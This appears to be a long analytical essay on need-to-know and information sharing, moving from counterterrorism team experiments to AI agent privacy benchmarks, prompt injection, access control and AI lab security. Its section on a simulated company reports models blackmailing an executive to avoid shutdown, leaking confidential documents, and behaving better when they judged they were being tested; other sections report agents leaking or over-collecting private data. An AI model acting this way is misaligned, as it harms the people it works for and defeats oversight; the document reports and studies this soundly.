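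*Knowledge Sharing as a Contingency in the Design of Counterterrorism Organizations* (Nissen and Leweling, 2010) reports on 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students. All had served in the military or the government, and several had worked in intelligence. Two of the four teams could exchange only facts, while the other two could also send one another "postcards" with their best guesses about the plot. Scores for speed and accuracy run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

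| Structure | What players could exchange | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Facts only | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Hierarchy | Facts only | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Open | Facts and guesses | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Hierarchy | Facts and guesses | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Overall, the open structure scored higher than the hierarchy on speed (0.47 against 0.33) and slightly higher on accuracy (0.69 against 0.66), though the accuracy difference could easily be due to chance. The speed advantage came entirely from sessions where players could exchange guesses. When they could exchange only facts, the two structures performed almost identically, so letting everyone see all the raw facts brought no measurable benefit in this game. Exchanging guesses made both structures more accurate but roughly halved the hierarchy's speed score, perhaps because players waited for their leaders' views.

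The experiment used only four teams, and each facts-only row in the table comes from a single team that played four times, so one unusually quick or slow team could have produced the result. Nissen and Leweling based their statistics on 210 individual answers. Players on the same team saw much the same evidence, so treating their answers as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

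In an earlier set of sessions, reported in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, Leweling and Nissen (2007) found that teams that moved from the hierarchy to the open structure did as well as before or better, while teams that moved the other way did worse at first and then recovered. An agency that tightens access after a leak might see a similar temporary drop in performance while its staff learn whom to ask, on top of any lasting loss.

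### When connected groups agree too soon

Close links spread mistakes as well as discoveries. If 15 analysts each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and judge it independently, the majority will be right about 79 per cent of the time. If 14 of them copy the first to speak, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, although the group will be unanimous and will probably feel more certain.

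In a 2011 study, Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland. Students who saw other people's estimates revised their own towards them and grew more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate.

Simulations suggest that the best amount of connection depends on how long a group has. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) summarises one that Lazer and Friedman published in 2007. Simulated agents looked for good solutions to a complicated problem and could adopt better ones from the agents they were linked to. Highly connected networks did better in the short run because a fairly good solution spread quickly, but then everyone stopped looking. Agents in poorly connected networks kept trying different things for longer and eventually found better solutions. The philosopher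 Kevin Zollman got a similar result, also in 2007, with simulated scientists who had to find out which of two methods was better. Fully connected communities agreed soonest but were more likely to settle on the worse method.

Mason and Watts (2012) ran a large experiment with real people and seemed to find the opposite. Groups that explored more again did better in the long run, but these were the groups with short paths between members. Shore and colleagues think the two results are compatible, because a network can have short paths without much clustering. Clustering is the extent to which the people you are linked to are also linked to each other. If Ann, Bob and Carol all talk to each other, each soon hears the same ideas from two directions. Shore and colleagues point out that more clustering went with less exploration in both studies. Links to people in different circles may therefore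 do less harm to independent thinking than the same number of links within one circle.

They then adapted ELICIT to separate the search for facts from the search for explanations. They recruited 417 people to play in networks of 16. Players could search for clues by keyword, send them to their neighbours in the network, register theories about the plot and see their neighbours' theories. Some networks consisted of four closely linked teams of four with few links between teams, while others had links spread out with no distinct teams.

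Shore and colleagues found that members of close teams turned up fewer duplicate facts, because they knew what their teammates had already found and looked for something else. But members of these teams also copied one another's theories more, so the network as a whole produced fewer different explanations. On balance, the networks made up of close teams, including one that arranged them in a hierarchy, solved the most, because a shortage of facts held people back more in this game than a shortage of theories did.

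That result somewhat supports compartments, provided that people inside each one talk freely and a few links connect it to the others. It also suggests that closer links between analysts might not help in cases like the airliner plot, where they had enough facts but too few theories. Such links might have reinforced their shared focus on attacks inside Yemen.

### What kind of task favours connection

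Whether connection helps depends partly on how much time a group has. A team that must stop an attack tomorrow should spread its best guess at once, even if a slower group might have found a better one. An office that spends years estimating a country's weapons programme has time to keep two groups of analysts apart until each has written down its conclusions.

It also matters whether people can recognise a right answer when they see one. If an analyst finds the passport number that links two reports, her colleagues can check it, so copying her does no harm. They cannot check an estimate of a foreign leader's intentions in the same way, so if they copy it they are relying on the person who made it. Connecting people is therefore safest when they share facts and most dangerous when they share judgements. Agencies could circulate evidence immediately and hold back assessments until several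 people have made their own.

The capacity of the channel can reverse a result. In experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1950, five-person groups solved information problems better when all messages went through one person than when everyone could write to everyone. Shore and colleagues explain that players could use only one link at a time, so people in the fully connected groups could not tell who already knew what. In the centralised groups, the person at the centre eventually received everything. This is the best experimental support for the hub in the formal models, but the hub had little to handle in a group of five people passing short notes.

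Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt, in *Team Network and Performance*, describe the usual finding that groups organised around a central person do best at basic tasks and decentralised groups do best at complex ones. But *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence* presents experimental evidence that a central person can help when a group has to abandon an established answer that is no longer right. SOE needed to do much the same about its Dutch radios, but its leaders, who were at the centre, refused.

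### Suspicion and planted falsehoods

Powley and Nissen used ELICIT to study what happens when players distrust one another. Their 136 players were military officers and government employees taking a graduate course. Before the game, some read that their colleagues were able, honest and generous with information. Others read that people in earlier sessions had enjoyed undermining their teams by releasing false information, and were told to "be wary of moles and free-riders".

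Among players who had read the friendly message, the open structure was faster and more accurate than the hierarchy. That combination gave the best results of all. Among those who had read the warning, the hierarchy was faster and the two structures were about equally accurate. Trust made almost no difference to the hierarchy's accuracy, probably because its players had fixed colleagues and jobs and did not need to decide whom to believe.

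Powley and Nissen describe a warning about moles but no actual mole, so their experiment measured suspicion rather than deception. The result still matters to an agency with open networks, because an adversary may be able to remove much of the benefit of openness by convincing staff that a traitor is among them, without recruiting anyone. However, the experiment had only enough players for two teams in each condition, and Powley and Nissen called for someone to repeat it.

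In his conformity experiments of the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length. The others in the room were actors, who all gave the same wrong answer on certain trials. On those trials, participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, even though they could see the lines for themselves. They did so far less often when one actor answered correctly. This ally mattered because he had looked at the same evidence and had not joined the others, much as MI6 and the Royal Air Force each had their own grounds for doubting the Dutch radios.

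Asch's participants needed no facts from one another. When a group's facts are divided, pooling them can protect against planted falsehoods, as a milder example from Stasser and Titus shows. Suppose all three members know four facts for A and four for B, and each also knows a different fact for A, so each sees five facts for A and four for B. If a deceiver plants two false facts for B where everyone can read them, each member will count six for B and five for A, but the group's combined count will still be seven to six for A. The deceiver would need to plant four falsehoods to put B ahead in the combined count.

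The protection depends on members sharing all their information, and the hidden profile experiments show that groups rarely do. Any member can mention a falsehood that everyone has read, so it will come up more often than the true facts that contradict it. If listeners count each repetition as fresh evidence, two planted items could outweigh many true ones. Groups also tend to neglect anything that only one person knows, which would protect them from a single deceived analyst but would also make them ignore the one analyst who had noticed the deception.

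### From short puzzles to intelligence agencies

The eightfold figure from the 2012 analysis applies to problems that experimenters designed to mislead groups. In most of the ways Stasser and Titus considered for dividing the facts, members who shared nothing would still have chosen the right option, because each member's facts favored the same option as the full set. Nobody knows how often the facts in an intelligence agency form a hidden profile. If they rarely do, divided information does much less harm than the experiments suggest.

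The students also had to rely on memory, because Stasser and Titus collected the candidates' descriptions before the discussion. An analyst can reopen a file, search it or send it to a colleague. But everything the students read concerned the choice they had to make. The reviewers in San Diego had to pick Hasan's messages out of thousands of others, and nobody had told them that there was a decision to make.

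Experience does not seem to remove the problem. *Zoom and its Discontents* cites a study of clinical teams in which wrong diagnoses were significantly more likely when members held different parts of the case. Doctors have expert knowledge and a serious reason to get a diagnosis right. The ELICIT players were also closer to real analysts than undergraduates are, but their sessions lasted about an hour, and they had no careers or sources to protect and no rival agency to outdo.

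The ELICIT experiments scored teams on speed and accuracy, but no player could leak a fact, so the experiments did not measure how much damage a disloyal player could do under either structure. The game's software records who sent each fact to whom and when. Researchers could therefore secretly appoint one player in each team as a spy, add a few false clues to the set, and count the facts that reached the spy. The same session would then measure both how quickly an open team solves the plot and how much it gives away.

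## Tests of AI agents as holders of secrets and as persuaders

Unlike the ELICIT experiments, tests of AI agents often measure leaks as well as performance. Researchers give an agent a job and some secrets, then check how much of the job it did and how many secrets it passed on. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using the files, tools and accounts it is given. The agents in these tests run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

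### How an agent differs from a human insider

A person with wide access leaves most of it unused. In the formal model, ten analysts could open every file but would seldom read both of two clues. An agent that can search everything its account can reach is much more likely to find both, which is a strong reason to give agents wide access. But that ability to search also removes a safeguard agencies never planned, because their staff were too busy to read most of the files they could open.

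The same AI agent may serve thousands of people. If it can read files that some of them aren't allowed to see, it has to decide in every conversation what it can tell the user. Its mistakes are also likely to repeat, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses, while employees' weaknesses differ. The formula for independent leakers therefore understates the chance that many copies will fail together.

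Agents can also combine scattered information cheaply. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who posts a conference's acceptance email with the personal details masked and mentions that it is for a first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the site displays the city. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and universities. An agent that combines these can narrow the poster down to a first author at a university in that city. A patient person could do the same, but would rarely do it for every name on a list.

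An agent can also give away a secret piece by piece. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tested agents that read a company's private documents and then searched the web to answer a question. Each search may look harmless, but someone who sees several can infer what the company is working on. Agents built on six openly available models often leaked company information this way, and training them only to do the task better made the leaks worse.

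Outsiders can also give an agent orders. If a stranger emails a cleared employee asking for the personnel files, the employee will not normally send them. An agent might, because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that telling an agent to ignore every instruction in a document would not solve the problem, because the agent has to follow some of them, such as those in a tool's manual. They add that a document can mislead an agent without giving it orders, since the agent must act on what it reads. In that respect, an agent is as exposed to planted falsehoods as the readers of the CIA's tainted reports were.

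### Do agents keep to what a task needs?

Privacy researchers have a version of need-to-know called data minimisation, under which a system uses personal information only if the task requires it. Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, tested whether AI agents follow this principle, using 246 tasks on working copies of three websites: a discussion forum, a shop and a service where programmers share code. In one task, the user gave the agent a chat between colleagues and asked it to comment on a proposed code change. The chat also mentioned that a colleague named Rachel would soon be away. The agent approved the change and mentioned her absence in its public comment.

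Agents built on three versions of GPT-4 leaked irrelevant private information in 25 to 46 per cent of tasks. Those built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models did so in 10 to 12 per cent. Most leaks came from tasks that required a lot of writing. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

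The researchers also asked the models directly whether it would be acceptable to share each secret, and concluded that such questions make a model look more discreet than it is. Their main results support this for GPT-4o, which gave the discreet answer 92 per cent of the time but kept the secret in only 64 per cent of tasks. But GPT-4 Turbo behaved about as well as its answers suggested, and the Llama models behaved better than theirs did. Direct questions are therefore a poor test, because they can overstate or understate a model's discretion.

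An agent can also collect more information than it needs without revealing any of it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents opened in 1,182 cases where nobody was trying to trick them. Every task could be completed without opening unneeded information. For example, an agent that needed two laboratory results could request only those two fields or the patient's whole record, which included a home address and a national identity number.

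All ten models took data they did not need, in 7 to 52 per cent of cases depending on the model. A small Llama model had the lowest rate but completed only 54 per cent of its tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest and completed 86 per cent. Models that completed more tasks generally took unnecessary data more often. GPT-5.1 was a partial exception, because it completed nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but took unnecessary data in only 21 per cent of cases.

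Some of the files carried a warning such as "confidential". Zhang and colleagues found that five models were more likely to reveal secrets in cases with a warning than in cases without one, and three were less likely. The cases differed in other ways too, so this does not prove that warnings make leaks more likely, but it does show that an agency can't rely on a classification stamp to keep an agent out of a file that its account can open.

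The benchmark counts a file as unnecessary if the agent could have finished the task without it, even if the file would have helped to confirm the answer. This strict need-to-know standard penalises some behaviour that an agency might want, such as opening another file to check a conclusion. An agent that behaved like the Fort Hood investigator, who never saw Hasan's later messages, would do well on this test.

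*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated office. In each of 125 scenarios, an agent had to write to somebody on its user's behalf, usually after retrieving four facts the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get. Nine models revealed at least one forbidden fact in 16 to 51 per cent of scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often but passed on only 53 per cent of the necessary facts, while Grok-3 leaked most often and passed on 95 per cent.

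The agents were most likely to leak secrets when writing to the user's superiors, and generally less likely when writing to outsiders. When the user told GPT-5 to be thorough and listed useful sources that the user had not checked for secrets, its rate of violations nearly doubled, and it conveyed fewer of the facts that the recipient needed. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 wrote more useful messages than smaller ones but leaked more, possibly because the smaller versions overlooked secrets in long documents.

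### What restraint costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to protect private information. It helps, but at some cost in usefulness:

| Test and model | Leaks before | Leaks after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues, GPT-4o | 36% | 9% | 46% of tasks completed | 42% |
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 46% | 18% | 34% of tasks completed | 32% |
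| Zharmagambetov and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 35% of tasks completed | 31% |
| Fu and colleagues, GPT-5 | 28% | 21% | 93% of needed facts conveyed | 81% |

GPT-4o leaked much less and lost little in return. GPT-5 did much worse in the office test, where the instruction removed about a quarter of the violations and about an eighth of the useful content. Asking GPT-5 to think about who was writing to whom worked slightly better. It then committed violations in 22 per cent of scenarios and conveyed 85 per cent of the needed facts. The office test is closer to intelligence work because secrets and useful facts are in the same documents. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a similar instruction cut unnecessary collection from 21 to 12 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 48 to 36 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

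These results do not show that agents are less discreet than people, because the main comparisons did not include human employees. A clerk who wanted two laboratory results would probably open the whole record too. Developers have since replaced most of these models, but more capable models were not reliably more discreet in these tests, so it would be unwise to assume without testing that newer models no longer have this problem.

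### Agents that negotiate with one another

Sometimes a secret is relevant to the task, and keeping it makes the task harder. Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025), in *MAGPIE*, built 200 negotiations around this difficulty, each with three to seven agents. In one, agents for an energy regulator, a power company and others had to agree on a renewable energy project. A confidentiality agreement required the regulator's agent to conceal that a large data centre was coming, but the agent told the power company's agent that it was in a hurry because of a "new mega project".

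When nobody told the agents which facts were private, GPT-5 leaked 35 per cent of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 per cent. With explicit instructions and stated penalties, the rates fell to 25 and 51 per cent. Most leaks were hints like the regulator's. GPT-5 fully revealed only 5 per cent of the private facts after explicit instructions, but a hint can be enough to give a secret away to somebody who already knows part of it.

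The agents were also bad at reaching agreement. GPT-4 did best, reaching a deal in 14 per cent of negotiations, or 9 per cent when instructed to keep secrets. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never reached one. An earlier version of the benchmark, *MAGPIE* (2025), had 158 tasks. Agents' success rate averaged 30 per cent overall but only 6 per cent in tasks where they leaked a tenth or less of their secrets.

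An agent that says little about anything will both leak little and achieve little, so secrecy itself may not have caused the failures. Juneja and colleagues also designed every scenario so that the agents could solve it if they knew one another's secrets. As in a hidden-profile task, this design makes sharing look more valuable than it would be in a random sample of office work.

An auditor who checks only the final output of a group of AI agents misses much of the leakage. According to *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026), El Yagoubi and colleagues found that sensitive data leaked in messages between agents at a rate of 69 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in final outputs.

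*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) describes a test similar to planting a spy in an ELICIT team. The test has 144 cases, and in each, an adversary controls one or two agents. The designers specify which agent may receive each fact, and in some cases which harmless facts would together reveal a protected one. A defence has to prevent both direct leaks and leaks through combined facts while letting the honest agents finish their work.

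### Sending the least that will do

Removing secret words from a message does not always remove the secret. Suppose an agent has a calendar showing that its user is in hospital every Tuesday morning, and a second agent is trying to arrange a meeting. If the first agent deletes the word "hospital" and shares the calendar, the second can still see that the user is unavailable every Tuesday morning and may infer why. To arrange the meeting, the first agent only has to share one time when the user is free.

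*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a protocol called minimum-necessary communication. The designer of an application writes several possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare receipt. The system sends the least revealing one that still lets the recipient do its job. Software also enforces who may receive the message, how long it lasts, and whether anyone may forward or store it. This resembles the ORCON stamp, except that the software blocks forwarding instead of relying on the recipient to ask first.

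To measure leakage, the researchers had other models guess a secret, first from the final output alone and then with the agents' internal messages as well. When agents shared everything, the messages improved the guesses by 33 to 67 percentage points, depending on the guessing model. Redaction and limits on which facts an agent could open reduced this advantage but did not eliminate it, because agents could still reveal clues to the secret in the conclusions they drew from the facts. The advantage disappeared when agents sent only the minimal message.

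The researchers then ran the 200 MAGPIE negotiations on three small open models:

| What agents could send | Tasks completed | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37% | 33 points |
| Minimal messages | 57% | 4 points |
| Minimal messages, with a limit on total disclosure | 47% | 3 points |
| The same, with a trusted intermediary for difficult cases | 38% | 2 points |

Restricting the messages improved the agents' work, perhaps because small models do better with less to read. Stricter limits then undid most of that improvement and reduced leakage only slightly further. The limit on total disclosure resembles the risk budget that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2007, but it counts what a series of messages reveals together, which their basic formula did not. Raising this limit helped the agents complete more tasks up to a point, after which leakage kept rising with no further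 gain in tasks completed.

The restricted agents had a large advantage, however, because somebody had already worked out what each recipient might need. Takai and Ferguson doubted that the Pentagon could do this for its job roles. In another test of 400 cases, the recipient sometimes needed evidence drawn from the secret itself. Agents that shared everything completed 87 per cent of these tasks and exposed forbidden information in 58 per cent. Agents that sent minimal messages exposed it in only 4 per cent, but they completed only 68 per cent of the tasks. Using a trusted intermediary to do the secret part of the work raised completion to 80 per cent and reduced exposure to 2 per cent. The intermediary is another hub, so its security matters a great deal.

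### Least privilege without a fixed job

Computer security has long used a rule called least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its work requires. The rule suits a phone app, which has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list what it needs. An agent's purpose changes with each request, so somebody, or some program, has to work out the right permissions every time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one entry in a list of software problems. The agent should be able to open that entry and write in its comment box, with no other access to the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the entry, the agent no longer needs permission to write.

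Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the current task needs them. They cite Progent, a system that restricts agents by checking each action against written permissions. In one set of tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 41 to 2 per cent without making the agents much less useful. But the permissions still have to be written, and most users are not security experts.

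The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it decides to do the job. In an example from Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, an agent has to write a report. It could process a few approved records on its own machine, or send a much larger dataset to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan may be essential to that plan, yet the first plan makes most of them unnecessary. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look for an adequate plan π such that

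A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent already has. Only if no such plan exists should it ask for more. They also suggest letting an agent explore with limited access before it requests permission to carry out a plan. This is much like separating discovery from retrieval, and it has the same weakness.

The limits on a person's approval can be lost before a computer acts on it. Suppose a manager approves sending one summary to Alice. If the system turns this into a general permission to send email, the summary can go to Bob even if every later check works correctly. The same thing happens when one agent tells another that the manager "approved the release" and leaves out the recipient. Zhou and Zhang want systems to keep a link to the original approval, so that a later check can recover its terms.

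*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents adjust how much they reveal to each person, rather than only granting or refusing access. In its example, a senior manager and a junior analyst ask the same agent to summarise a financial report. The manager gets detailed figures and clients' names, while the analyst gets an overview without them. This would be very useful in an intelligence agency, where a refusal often leaves an analyst with nothing. But it depends on software judging what each person should learn, and models were unreliable at that in the office tests. Li and colleagues would leave the judgement to a separate component with formal rules. They have not yet built this component.

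### Why nobody can follow a secret through a language model

Some agents can't do their work without a secret, so they must be given access and the secret controlled after that. Information-flow control does this by labeling each piece of data and carrying the label along as a program uses the data. If a payroll program adds a secret bonus to a public salary, the total becomes secret too. The date stays public because the program calculates it without using the bonus. The software checks the label when data reaches an exit, such as an outgoing email.

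This works because the software can see which inputs went into each result. In a language model, every word of the output may depend on everything the model has read, and nobody can yet calculate reliably which inputs mattered. The only safe assumption is that the output carries all the labels:

label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ … ∪ label(input n)

Under this rule, if an agent reads 50 documents from 50 compartments and then writes a lunch invitation, only a person admitted to all 50 may read the invitation. Soon almost everything carries every label, and the labels are useless. Christodorescu and colleagues call this label explosion. Software could instead label only text that repeats a secret's wording, but it would miss a paraphrase or a conclusion drawn from the secret.

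A partial solution is to keep some of the work outside the model. In the CaMeL system, a model turns the user's request into a short program. A separate interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so it can check, for example, whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted web page. Christodorescu and colleagues note that such designs give up some of an agent's ability to change course when it learns something new. They suit tasks such as sending a file to a known address, but an analyst's agent that has to read freely and write a judgement needs that flexibility.

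Human officials pose a similar problem, because nobody can trace exactly how a secret briefing influenced a later memo. Agencies rely on the official's judgement and the threat of prosecution. An AI agent's judgement is less proven, and the agent cannot be prosecuted.

### Models in a simulated company

In the tests described so far, the agents leaked by accident or because somebody misled them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested whether a model would deliberately harm its employer. They gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

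Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In another scenario, the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and an outsider who shared that goal asked for confidential documents. Models from every developer leaked or blackmailed in at least some runs. Direct instructions not to leak or blackmail reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

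The obvious criticism is that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers conceded that they had closed off the harmless options, that placing the damaging facts side by side might have cued the models, and that they knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research of this kind to early studies of ape language, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was a test. This weakens the theory that it was playing along with a test, but does not rule it out, because a model's stated belief may not be what drives its behaviour.

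Anthropic's newer models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released three months later, almost never misbehaved in these scenarios. However, it often said it was probably being tested, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, misbehaviour rose in some of their evaluations. A low score is therefore encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of how a model behaves outside tests than it appears to be.

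These percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent would betray a real employer, but the case for limiting an agent's access does not depend on them. To blackmail the executive, the model had to know about the shutdown plan and the affair, neither of which it needed to know for its job. An agent that could open only business correspondence relevant to its work would have had nothing to threaten him with.

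### Persuading the people who have access

An AI system without access to a secret might try to get it from someone who has it, much as Snowden persuaded co-workers to give him their credentials. Experiments suggest that AI systems are at least as good as ordinary people at changing people's minds.

Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 per cent of the debates that were not a draw. Without those details, it did about as well as a human. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports a study of 19 models and 707 political issues with about 77,000 British participants. Personal details made little difference in that study. Models persuaded mainly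 by supplying many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions also tended to make more false ones. If the larger study is right, restricting access to personnel files will do little to protect staff from persuasion.

Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing deception in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Some of their 1,242 participants took a quiz for money while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them to a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus. Quiz takers followed the model's advice about 8 percentage points more often than a human's, and the model was better at leading them to both right and wrong answers.

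None of these studies asked anyone to break a rule. An official who hands over a file risks prison, whereas a volunteer who changes an opinion about taxes risks nothing, so the studies' success rates can't be applied to leaks. But a persuader inside an organisation could succeed even with a low rate. By the formula for leaks, if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an AI system that approaches 5,000 people with access to a file has a more than 99 per cent chance of persuading at least one. That rate is invented, but software can make thousands of attempts far more cheaply than a foreign intelligence officer can.

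Contact with a second source may be the best protection against a persuasive AI. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model could raise belief in the theory about as well as it could lower it, and the people it misled trusted AI more afterwards. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the effect. An official who receives a persuasive but odd request should therefore be free to discuss it with someone outside the conversation. Strict compartment rules can forbid this, as Leo Marks found when his superior told him to keep his doubts about the Dutch radios to himself.

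## Case reports from AI companies

Like intelligence agencies, companies that build advanced AI have to decide how many of their staff may see their secrets. An engineer who can read a colleague's code can correct it or build on it, but can also copy it for a competitor. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic tightened their internal security while giving a few outside evaluators a closer look at their work.

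AI companies hold trade secrets, such as training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lose their value when rivals or spies learn them. They also hold facts about danger, for instance that one of their agents has broken into somebody's server. These facts are often useless until they reach outsiders who can act on them, such as the people who can repair the server. A company that guards both kinds of information in the same way will keep warnings from people who need them. Facts that belong to both groups are the hardest to handle.

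### Tents and shared code

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided some of its research into compartments called "tents". During development of its o1 model, people on the project had to check that a colleague belonged to the same tent before discussing the model in shared office space. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers, put fingerprint readers on certain rooms and blocked internet connections that nobody had specifically approved. One insider told the newspaper that at first people got access to everything or nothing, and that the company later learned to give them access to particular pieces of work.

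Tents don't stop people from looking up what their colleagues aren't allowed to tell them. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described this problem to Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, widely used services for sharing code and messages.

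A single repository lets engineers reuse one another's work and trace a fault from one team's program into another's. Its complexity may also have deterred some thieves. AI agents can now search that much material, so OpenAI may have lost some protection even though no one's permissions changed.

OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its shared repository contains neither the weights nor all of its code. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents. If that is right, the company had protected its most valuable files but left a wide range of moderately sensitive material open. AsiaOne relies mostly on anonymous sources, including former employees who may not know the current arrangements. But in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure,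 which suggests that the company accepted part of the criticism.

Staff had been raising such concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The WMD Commission found that intelligence officials were punished for leaks but not for failing to share information. AI executives have the opposite incentive, because a late product costs money immediately and a theft may never be discovered.

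The companies have turned to former intelligence officers for help. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that include monitoring its own staff. Meta has gone furthest in physically separating staff. Its Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

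As Constantin notes, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have been applying for its jobs, and that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they join. Vetting helps only with the impostors, so the company also has to limit what each employee can access.

### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on October 9 and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement, adds that Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and that the recorder's contents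 were encrypted.

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had no authority to use the room, but cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near it about six times in September. The room had no camera until OpenAI found the recorder and installed one, which filmed him going in and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The rule about who could enter was strict enough, but until the company added the camera, it had no good way of knowing whether people obeyed.

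He allegedly used an internal tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. AsiaOne reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company.

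This is aggregation. Most employees need to see calendars and room sizes, and a travel plan seems harmless to anyone arranging a trip. A spy who combines all three can work out which room to bug and when. An AI assistant that searches everything makes this easy even for an unskilled employee, and laboratory tests suggest that such assistants are bad at deciding what each person should learn. But the assistant can also record every question, so a company that reviewed the records could ask why an engineer wanted to know the capacity of rooms he was not allowed to use.

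OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about those files, but it does not cover executives' conversations, which the recorder was in a position to capture. Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls might have made it harder to choose which room to bug, but they would not have stopped the people in it from talking.

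### RAND's advice on model weights

Model weights deserve stricter rules than most secrets because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and without paying to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND urged companies to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people authorised to access them. They also recommended insider-threat programmes, tests by skilled outside attackers, and hardware that protects weights while a model is running. They defined five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations.

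The formula for leaks supports the advice to limit how many people have access. It implies that cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 makes a theft by one of them roughly 20 times less likely.

Restricting access to the weights mostly just inconveniences staff, because hardly anybody needs to read them. A researcher needs to give the model inputs and study what it does, and a well-designed interface can allow that without letting her copy the file. RAND therefore also told companies to harden the interfaces through which staff use a model. An intelligence analyst, however, can use a report only by reading it, so need-to-know restrictions leave an intelligence agency with less understanding.

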